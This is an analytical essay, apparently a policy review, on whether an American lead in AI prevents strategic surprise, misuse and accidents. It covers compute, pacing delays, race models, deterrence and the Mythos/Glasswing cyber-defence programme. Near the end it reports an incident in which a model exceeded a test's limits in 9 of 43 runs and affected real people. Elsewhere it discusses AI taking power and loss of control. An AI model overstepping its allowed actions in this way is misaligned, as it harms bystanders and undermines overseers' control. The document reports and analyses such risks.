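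One of his conclusions doesn't depend on the conversion. If both sides have equally good AI, the American laboratory can match its rival's speed by using as much compute, which is 1/3.5, or about 29 per cent, of its own. It can use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as its rival, it would go about 1.4 times as fast by the square-root rule and still have more than 40 per cent of its compute left.

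The advantage hasn't shown up in the record. A country whose research went 1.9 times as fast would gain almost 11 months on its rival every year, but Epoch AI's two averages differ by one month. Leaks could explain this, since Chinese laboratories can copy some discoveries instead of making them. It's also possible that compute has only recently begun to substitute for researchers, and Parrack does expect it to become a better substitute as AI improves. In that case his 1.9 is a forecast, and someone who doubts that AI will soon do most AI research has little reason to rely on it.

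Parrack's third argument concerns what he calls AI manpower. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them, and he treats nine as a minimum. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If China spends half of its compute on research, it has 0.5 units left for everything else. If one American laboratory matches that research spending, the United States has 8.5 units left, or 17 times as much, which is the source of his figure of "roughly 17 times". But he also writes that each American laboratory could match the Chinese effort. If three do, they use 1.5 units, which leaves 7.5, and the ratio falls to 15.

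The ratios of 9 and 17 are both very large, and a little misleading. The ratio rises only because China has moved half of its chips out of deployment. The American surplus in deployed compute is 8 units both before and after the change, or 7 afterward if three laboratories match China.

The claim that each laboratory could match half of China's compute for "a small fraction of its own" has a more serious problem. The nine-to-one ratio is between countries, while the ratio of 3.5 is between single companies. If China has one unit of compute and its largest laboratory holds a fifth of that, or 0.2 units, the laboratory's American counterpart has 0.7. The American laboratory would then need about 70 per cent of its compute to match a Chinese research programme of 0.5 units. One objection Parrack himself lists is that China might pool its compute and the United States might be unable to. With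 numbers like these, an American government that wanted to slow its companies down might first have to make some of them work together.

Pooling weakens the manpower argument much less, because that argument relies only on the national total. It still requires export controls to hold and American compute to be available to the United States. The chips that Bresnick describes run Chinese models, so they do not clearly add to American manpower.

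### What particular delays would cost

Parrack deals with pacing in general. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effects of specific measures, including those Amodei proposed in November. Their model simulates how AI speeds up its own development.

They estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because researchers keep improving their methods with the models they have, and the training run uses those better methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The estimate depends on the assumption that research is the bottleneck and a big training run mostly applies its results. If researchers needed the larger pretrained model itself to make progress, a six-week wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by much more.

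Waiting periods have a larger effect, because they stop a company from using its newest model in its research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model as Lifland to estimate when artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive, so its results are not independent of Lifland's. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, proposes limiting the share of compute that a company may use to make its models more capable.

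| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before a new model may assist research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
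| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| | Superintelligence (60-day wait) | 126 days |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

Lifland warns that his figures for the longer wait are the middle of very wide ranges, and that they generously assume a rule that takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 60-day wait can delay progress by more than 60 days because each generation of models helps to build the next, so the delays add up. The total delay isn't far longer because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

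If the American lead is three or four months, the 14-day wait would probably still leave the United States ahead, even if every American company adopted it. The longer wait could use up the whole lead by the time of superintelligence, or about half of it if the private benchmarks are right and the gap is 8 to 10 months. The compute cap would cause a delay longer than the entire lead. Only the cap, at its lower end, would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, and Larsen and Dean think that even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking power.

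On Parrack's figures, the cap could also leave an American laboratory behind a Chinese one. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable. A Chinese laboratory with 1 unit of compute that did the same would use 0.64 units for this work. An American one with 3.5 units and a 15 per cent cap would use about 0.53, and under the square-root rule its research would be about a tenth slower. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that Parrack's margin is big enough for a moderate slowdown but not for one that other advocates of pacing would call adequate.

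Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, which the discussion so far has ignored. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could pace AI development alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore consider the relevant figure to be the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down, rather than today's gap.

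Nobody has measured how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models. If American companies slowed down, that dependence would do more to keep China from overtaking the United States than to preserve the American lead, because Chinese laboratories could keep copying models already released until they had nearly caught up. After that, they would have to rely on their own research, and their speed would depend on how many chips they had.

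## Whether a lead prevents strategic surprise

American leadership in AI could prevent strategic surprise in two ways. A country with the most capable models may see new dangers before its rivals do and have time to prepare. Its lead may also prevent a rival from suddenly gaining permanent superiority, the one surprise the country could never recover from. There is fairly good evidence that leading gives early notice of some dangers. It is much harder to judge whether any lead in AI could become permanent.

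### Finding a danger first

Developers test their models before releasing them, and the leader's tests can reveal dangerous abilities that rivals' models may later have. Trump's Action Plan describes this kind of preview. Defenders can use it to prepare, but only if someone looks for the danger and tells people who can act on it before the rival catches up.

The best recent example comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed a more serious discovery in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects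 the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The two companies said that they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish their methods.

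The government had known for months. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the private talks had been under way since the summer, and Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, that they had not broken the encryption but plausibly could with enough compute. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to the new standards immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a specialist in mathematical cryptography, was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). By contrast, DeepSeek's release of R1 surprised the officials but not the researchers.

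This strongly supports the idea that a leader gets early notice. The weaknesses would have existed whoever was ahead, and a foreign government that found them first would have had good reason to keep them secret. But the case also shows that many things have to go right for a lead to prevent surprise.

Defenders have little time, because the best Chinese models are only months behind America's. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, up to a year after the private warnings. Both are rich companies with plenty of experts, and most organisations will take longer. If an attack needs a great deal of compute, though, America's much larger supply of chips may protect it for longer than its lead in models would.

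Early notice also comes too late for some secrets, because better encryption cannot protect data that somebody has already copied. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock once the breakthroughs mature.

Rivals also have reason to steal a discovery of this kind. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. If China had stolen the work, American research would have helped cause the strategic surprise it was supposed to prevent.

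Finally, a government learns from a national lead only if the leading companies share what they know. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what new models can do, so a breakthrough could surprise their own government. Relations between the two are not always good. In the months before the cryptographic findings, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the government does not depend entirely on the companies' goodwill. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

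### Surprises that a lead did not prevent

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. Until then the United States had owned every atomic bomb in the world, but this lead did not prevent the surprise. American scientists knew how to build such a weapon and what it could do, but officials could learn little from this about how fast Soviet engineers were working. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the test among the influences that pushed the United States towards the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

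Sputnik is a more awkward case. In 1957, Americans knew that a satellite was possible but did not expect the seemingly backward Soviet Union to launch one first. Supporters of a lead can fairly reply that the United States was not ahead in launching satellites, so Sputnik shows what happens to a country that falls behind. But Americans were shocked partly because they believed they were ahead in technology generally, and that broad lead had made it easier to overlook a narrow field in which they were not ahead.

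DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the case that least supports the argument that leading prevents surprise. The United States had better models and far more compute, and export controls were keeping the best chips out of China. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that Chinese engineers responded by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had. Programmers had known this approach for decades but used it less as chips became cheaper and faster. American observers assumed that progress required more advanced hardware, and they misjudged what China could do without it. The American lead in chips had encouraged that assumption, and the controls meant to preserve the lead had given Chinese engineers a reason to work differently. Studying American models would not have revealed what this approach could achieve, because American developers had less need to use compute efficiently.

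Three famous surprises don't prove that a lead is useless. Dangers that a leading country handled early are much less likely to be remembered, so any list of surprises is biased against leaders. Still, in all three cases Americans knew that the technology was possible but misjudged the rival. A leading country learns a good deal about the technology but not much about who else is close to having it.

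### Surprises in how people use a technology

Langan Riekhof and Lin sort technological surprises into six kinds. The examples in the table are theirs, but the last column is an inference from the cases above.

| Kind of surprise | Example | What a lead in capability offers |
|---|---|---|
| A new science or technology emerges | Penicillin | Early notice, if the leader's own researchers make the discovery |
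| It arrives sooner than expected | The Soviet bomb of 1949 | Good knowledge of the leader's own progress, much less of a rival's |
| People find unintended uses for it | Hobby drones that spot artillery targets and drop grenades | Little, because people with different needs find different uses |
| It spreads unexpectedly fast | Facebook, which grew from a student network into a global source of news | Little, and the leader's exports may speed up the spread |
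| It has side effects years later | Asbestos, which industry used widely before its link to cancer was known | Some notice, if the leader also uses it first |
| It combines with other changes | The internet, once people had personal computers and smartphones | Little |

A lead in capability therefore helps mainly against surprise about a technology's emergence and, to some extent, its timing. Langan Riekhof and Lin think that surprises of emergence have become less likely because so much research is public, and that the greatest risks may now come from unplanned uses and slow disruption. If they are right, a lead protects best against the kind of surprise that matters less. The cryptographic findings are some evidence against their view, since several companies and a government kept a potentially revolutionary advance secret for months.

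Weaker opponents have often surprised stronger ones by using known weapons in unexpected ways. In 1962 American officials knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles but were surprised that it dared to put them in Cuba. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan used improvised bombs, a very old weapon, so effectively that they arguably prolonged the American involvement by years. A lead in adopting AI might do more to prevent surprises of this kind than a lead in models, because a country whose own firms and soldiers try many uses of AI will discover more of them. But such a country would still miss uses that only an enemy has reason to look for.

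### Watching rivals and preparing for the worst

A country can also avoid surprise by watching its rivals, which doesn't require being ahead. According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, scientific papers, patents and international business give ample early warning of most technologies, and the hard part is picking out what will matter. DeepSeek surprised officials because they lacked regular contact with the researchers who followed such sources. Langan Riekhof and Lin also recommend exercises in which scientists work under a rival's constraints. A team limited to the chips available in China might have tried DeepSeek's software methods. Such exercises fail when participants know too little about the rival and act as they themselves would.

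Intelligence on a rival's AI work is also incomplete. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House published with RAND, Miles Brundage thinks outsiders can estimate roughly how much compute a rival has, but find it harder to tell who controls a given data centre, what it is computing and which algorithms the rival's developers have discovered. Public sources will also become less useful if Chinese laboratories keep more of their best work secret.

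Even a good warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a communist build-up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Governments received many warnings of a global pandemic before COVID-19. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving someone in government the permanent job of arguing that unlikely events will happen. They also want reviews to ask why policymakers failed to prepare, because blaming the intelligence agencies excuses policymakers too easily.

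Resilience requires the least foresight, since a country can strengthen its defences without knowing who will attack them. The cryptographic case is a good example. Cryptographers developed the new standards because they feared quantum computers, and the standards turned out not to share the weaknesses that AI found. In July 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. His one exception was the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard mathematical problems on which cryptography relies. The American lead provided a warning, but the warning would have been of little use without the standards. The standards also protect anyone who adopts them, including countries with no frontier models.

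Resilience takes time to build, however, so early notice remains valuable. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, but a lead of a few months will not help a hospital that needs several years to replace its computers.

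### Whether a lead could become permanent

The argument so far assumes that a country can recover from a surprise. The United States recovered from Sputnik, and DeepSeek did not overtake the American laboratories. Advocates of a decisive lead fear that recursive self-improvement will prevent such a recovery in AI.

Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser when the White House issued its 2024 memorandum. In an essay reprinted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he and Tal Feldman argue that the value of a lead depends partly on whether AI reaches superintelligence and whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs. If superintelligence is possible and copying is hard, the first country to get there could gain a lasting technological, economic and military advantage, which they treat as the extreme case. If copying is easy, they expect the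 advantage to pass quickly and would put more effort into resilience. They would still try to stay at the frontier, because even a short period behind would leave "a meaningful window of vulnerability".

A follower can copy the leader quickly and still be far behind in capability, at least for a while. Suppose two laboratories each gain one level of capability a month, and the leader is four months ahead, which is four levels. The leader then automates its research and starts working ten times as fast. Four months later the follower does the same. By then the leader is 40 levels ahead, although the follower is still only four months behind and will catch up four months after the leader reaches some limit. The tenfold speedup is not an outlandish assumption, given a 2023 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues, in which more than half of the AI researchers saw at least an even chance that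 technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The importance of a lead therefore depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of capability would be enough for this. Very advanced AI might dominate a rival with only today's systems but not one slightly behind, so a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15. This usefully corrects the idea of a finish line. But with the numbers above, the leader would be 15 levels ahead after little more than a month, so the need for a large gap is reassuring only if self-improvement is slower than that.

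Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why such a gap might never open. Each advance at the frontier may take more resources than the last, while a follower can learn from the leader's models. A rival might also steal the leader's model. On a common five-level scale of security, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only the top level would stop a determined effort by a powerful state. In the example, a successful theft would erase the 40-level gap if the thief had the skill and chips to run and improve the model.

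Rivals could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles, though this is uncertain. A RAND analyst argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last reason is that the leader has to remain in control of its AI, and very fast self-improvement makes this harder. If the leader lost control, no country would have a decisive advantage. That is a good argument against racing for one, but it should not reassure anyone who fears a bad outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of their reasons conclusive.

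Countries further behind have more cause to worry. Segal thinks that if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of compute and capital, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up.

### What the nuclear monopoly gave the United States

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* says the bomb brought it "unparalleled international influence". But the monopoly did not let it dictate to the Soviet Union, which in those years rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly also did not stop Soviet scientists from building their own bomb, with the help of spies who had passed on the American design.

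The United States would probably have had to attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, and American leaders were not prepared to do so. Americans were in more danger after the monopoly ended. President John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

This history suggests that a large technical lead becomes permanent only if its owner is willing to use force or has another way to stop everyone else from catching up. Believers in a decisive AI advantage can reply that superintelligence might offer such a way, for instance by disabling a rival's weapons without killing millions. They can also argue that AI, unlike atomic bombs, might design its own successors. The atomic monopoly is therefore better evidence about how governments behave with a lead than about how long a lead in AI would last.

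### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

China already has nuclear weapons, so an American or Chinese lead in AI would be decisive in war only if it could overcome the other side's deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection from RAND and Perry World House that this is very unlikely. He says nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. America has thousands more warheads but has not been able to make North Korea disarm, and even an enormous AI-driven economy would not change that.

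To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic test, and Fearon cannot see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The enemy could also use decoys to make the strike harder. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command systems, but probably only for a time, and the enemy could disconnect those systems from outside networks.

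A perfect defence would be harder still, because missiles can change course at random and arrive among large numbers of decoys. Fearon also suggests that small nuclear devices could be smuggled in instead of arriving by missile, since smugglers already bring in huge quantities of drugs. He notes that new ideas take time to put into use, because even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, supplies and trained units.

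Fearon expected strong encryption, combined with random codes on paper, to keep messages to nuclear forces safe. In 2026, AI found weaknesses in widely used encryption that had looked secure a year earlier, and that encryption had to be replaced. His conclusion still holds, because AI found no weaknesses in the newer standards and no mathematical discovery would help an enemy read a truly random code that it had not seen and that the sender used only once.

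Other writers think Fearon underestimates how strange superintelligence could be. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says such a system might be a "wonder weapon", able to get past cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outwit any opponent. Rendall and colleagues compare speculation about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon would reply that if we assume AI could have any power consistent with physics, no policy makes sense, including a race, because nobody could trust even their own government with that power. Both points are reasonable. Fearon's analysis is a good guide to systems whose abilities people can roughly describe, but nobody has a reliable way to analyse systems beyond that.

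His argument also doesn't cover every kind of strategic surprise. He accepts that a country with better AI might seize territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep, and that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could make conventional operations much more effective, at least in the short run. Spying on an enemy's communications would also be damaging, and is unlikely to provoke a nuclear strike.

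Fear that deterrence will fail can cause harm even if deterrence holds. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China would expect to lose its great-power status or its ruling party if only the United States had superintelligence. If Fearon is right, that expectation is probably wrong about conquest, but Chinese leaders might act on it anyway. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon expects a country that felt less sure of its deterrent to build more weapons.

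### AI research by AI in 2026

Whether a lead can become permanent depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and the leading companies give different accounts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. That is closer to Amodei's view in September that AI was speeding up its own development.

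These statements are partly compatible, since AI can take over much of programming before it speeds up research as a whole, and DeepMind's position may have changed in the autumn. None of them describes a laboratory leaving the others behind. If self-improvement were already producing such a lead, the first sign would probably be one American company pulling away from the rest, because they have similar access to chips and talent. The American companies have stayed within a few months of each other, and the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models has grown by only about a month.

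A country that lost the lead in late 2026 could therefore expect to regain it, but that could change quickly. In the example of the two laboratories, the gap grows from 4 levels to 40 in as many months, so a government that waited for the gap to widen before worrying about a permanent lead would have very little time to respond.

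## Whether a lead reduces misuse and accidents

According to Biden's memorandum, American leadership would let like-minded countries and companies work together to reduce misuse and accidents. A lead might help by letting the leader be careful, or by giving defenders a new capability before attackers have it. For more than a decade, game theorists have studied how much caution a lead allows. The value of a head start to defenders became a practical question in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public.

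### How much caution a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the best-known model of this trade-off. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety is 0.25, its AI has a 25 per cent chance of working and a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

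A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows what the other can do. The leader would like to be completely safe, but if it slows down too much, the laggard can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead *L* and the enmity *e*. To draw level, the laggard has to cut its own safety to *s − L*, and that is also what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. The laggard has no reason to prefer either course when

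*s − L* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *L*/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of *L*/*e*, or 1 if *L*/*e* is greater than 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would gain by overtaking it, and if it were less safe, it would be taking unnecessary risks.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. The laggard could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.05, and its expected payoff from losing is also 0.05 (0.25 × (1 − 0.8)). Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5. A policy that widens the lead but makes the rival more hostile may therefore leave the leader no safer, as would happen if enmity started at 0.4 and doubled along with the lead.

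Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead matches the formula when enmity is 1. In that case, the laggard takes no precautions and the leader's safety equals its lead. If the laggard would rather lose than cause a disaster, it slows down a little too, and the leader can slow down by more than its lead. How far American companies could slow down therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers fear an accident.

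Adding teams reduces safety because it tends to shrink the leader's lead over the second-place team. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The leader is ahead by 0.2 on average with two teams, but by only 0.1 with five. If enmity is 0.8, the leader's average safety falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, any increase in precautions reduces speed by the same amount, the team with the best score is certain to win, each team moves only once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The model also assumes that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, which is why the leader uses its whole lead for safety. A real company could use its lead to win customers instead.

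### What later models change

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the race. A state with a better score is more likely to win but not certain to. As luck shrinks to zero, the results approach the formula above. Luck usually makes a race safer, since a state gains less by cutting corners on safety if it might lose anyway. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it began spending far more on building one.

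Luck also affects whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge makes very hostile teams more dangerous, because teams that see they are close drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when a small advantage is nearly certain to decide the race. Otherwise openness is safer on balance, because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Openness also matters for the leader, which will not use its lead to be careful if it wrongly thinks it is losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of American officials in the late 1950s, who believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles and the United States had 40.

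Two of their other results give less support to the case for a lead. If the loser can cause a disaster too, each side gains less from its own precautions, and both take fewer. AI seems closer to this situation than to one in which only the winner is dangerous. They also expect democracies to mind disasters more than autocracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties, but they find that a democracy is less careful when racing an autocracy that takes few precautions than when racing another democracy.

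*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, questions whether a lead is always safer than a tie. In their model, states can wait to use a risky technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard leaves the technology alone unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls when it catches up.

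Some experimental evidence supports the idea that those who fall behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a game in an experiment are a poor stand-in for governments.

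Chinese laboratories are capable and only months behind, which makes them the kind of laggard that Stafford and his co-authors worry about, at least if hostility is high. A two-year lead might discourage them from gambling, as Anthropic would hope, but extending the lead from three months to six might not.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best practical example for supporters of a lead. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, when Anthropic limited it to selected partners under Project Glasswing. At the time, Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

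Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on early results published on 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At one bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

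Fixing flaws was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. The table gives its figures for serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be both real and serious | 1,094 |
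| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic had not checked, which it reported at the maintainers' request. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been patched. This is partly because the count was early, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and the count probably missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

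So defenders had a real head start, but they could not use all of it because they found flaws far faster than they could repair them. A longer list of unrepaired flaws offers little protection, and it would be dangerous if somebody stole it. Companies repairing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a commercially available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Much of the benefit evidently didn't require exclusive access to the world's best model.

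It is harder to say how long the head start lasted. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model from September on Raschka's general measure, although a general score is weak evidence of hacking ability. A six-month head start is ample for an organisation that patches its software every few weeks.

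Anthropic's restrictions on its model were also useful because no other developer, American or Chinese, was selling an equivalent. If an American competitor had put one on general sale in May, the partners would have lost most of their advantage, even though the national lead over China would have been unchanged. How much such restrictions help therefore depends on the developer's lead over the least careful competitor close behind it.

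### Which allies were included

Glasswing did reach beyond the United States. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. BT became the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). A small number of Indian organisations also got access, but their names are not public (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*).

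This is close to what Biden's drafters described, except that a company chose the partners. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that CISA, the American government's own cyber-defence agency, got full access only around 10 June, two months after the launch, and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

Two days later, on 12 June, the government moved in the other direction. It issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. The restrictions also affected American defenders,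 as parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. In late June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*.

The cut-off was temporary, and Fable 5 later went back on general release. But it weakens the claim that a lead naturally produces cooperation among like-minded countries. The more valuable a model is, the more reason its home government has to keep it from foreigners, including allies. An ally whose hospitals and banks depended on such a model for their security would have learned in June that the US government could withdraw it overnight.

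### What the safety institutes have done together

Governments have also cooperated directly. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, whose founding members included Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. The members have mostly worked on testing. Their first joint exercise used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and showed that small differences in method could change the results. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. The American and British institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, before or around their release.

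Common methods are useful because governments that measure danger differently will struggle to agree on limits. But this work may not have needed an American lead. Any country can download and test an open-weight model, wherever it was built. A lead matters more for closed models, because an institute can test them before release only if the developer allows it, and American developers have been willing to give friendly governments access.

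The most revealing result of that access concerned an accident. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on tests in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

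In a good example of cooperation on accidents, a friendly government found something important about an American model and published it, and the developer investigated. But the test also caused the harm that the government reported, so outside testing of models this capable carries its own risks. The institute has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

### Are American developers more careful?

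A lead reduces misuse and accidents only if the leader behaves better than whoever would have led instead. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories publish safety evaluations, which supports Anthropic's complaint that Chinese laboratories publish fewer safety tests. The other 10 may test in private, but then their customers and foreign governments can't learn from the results.

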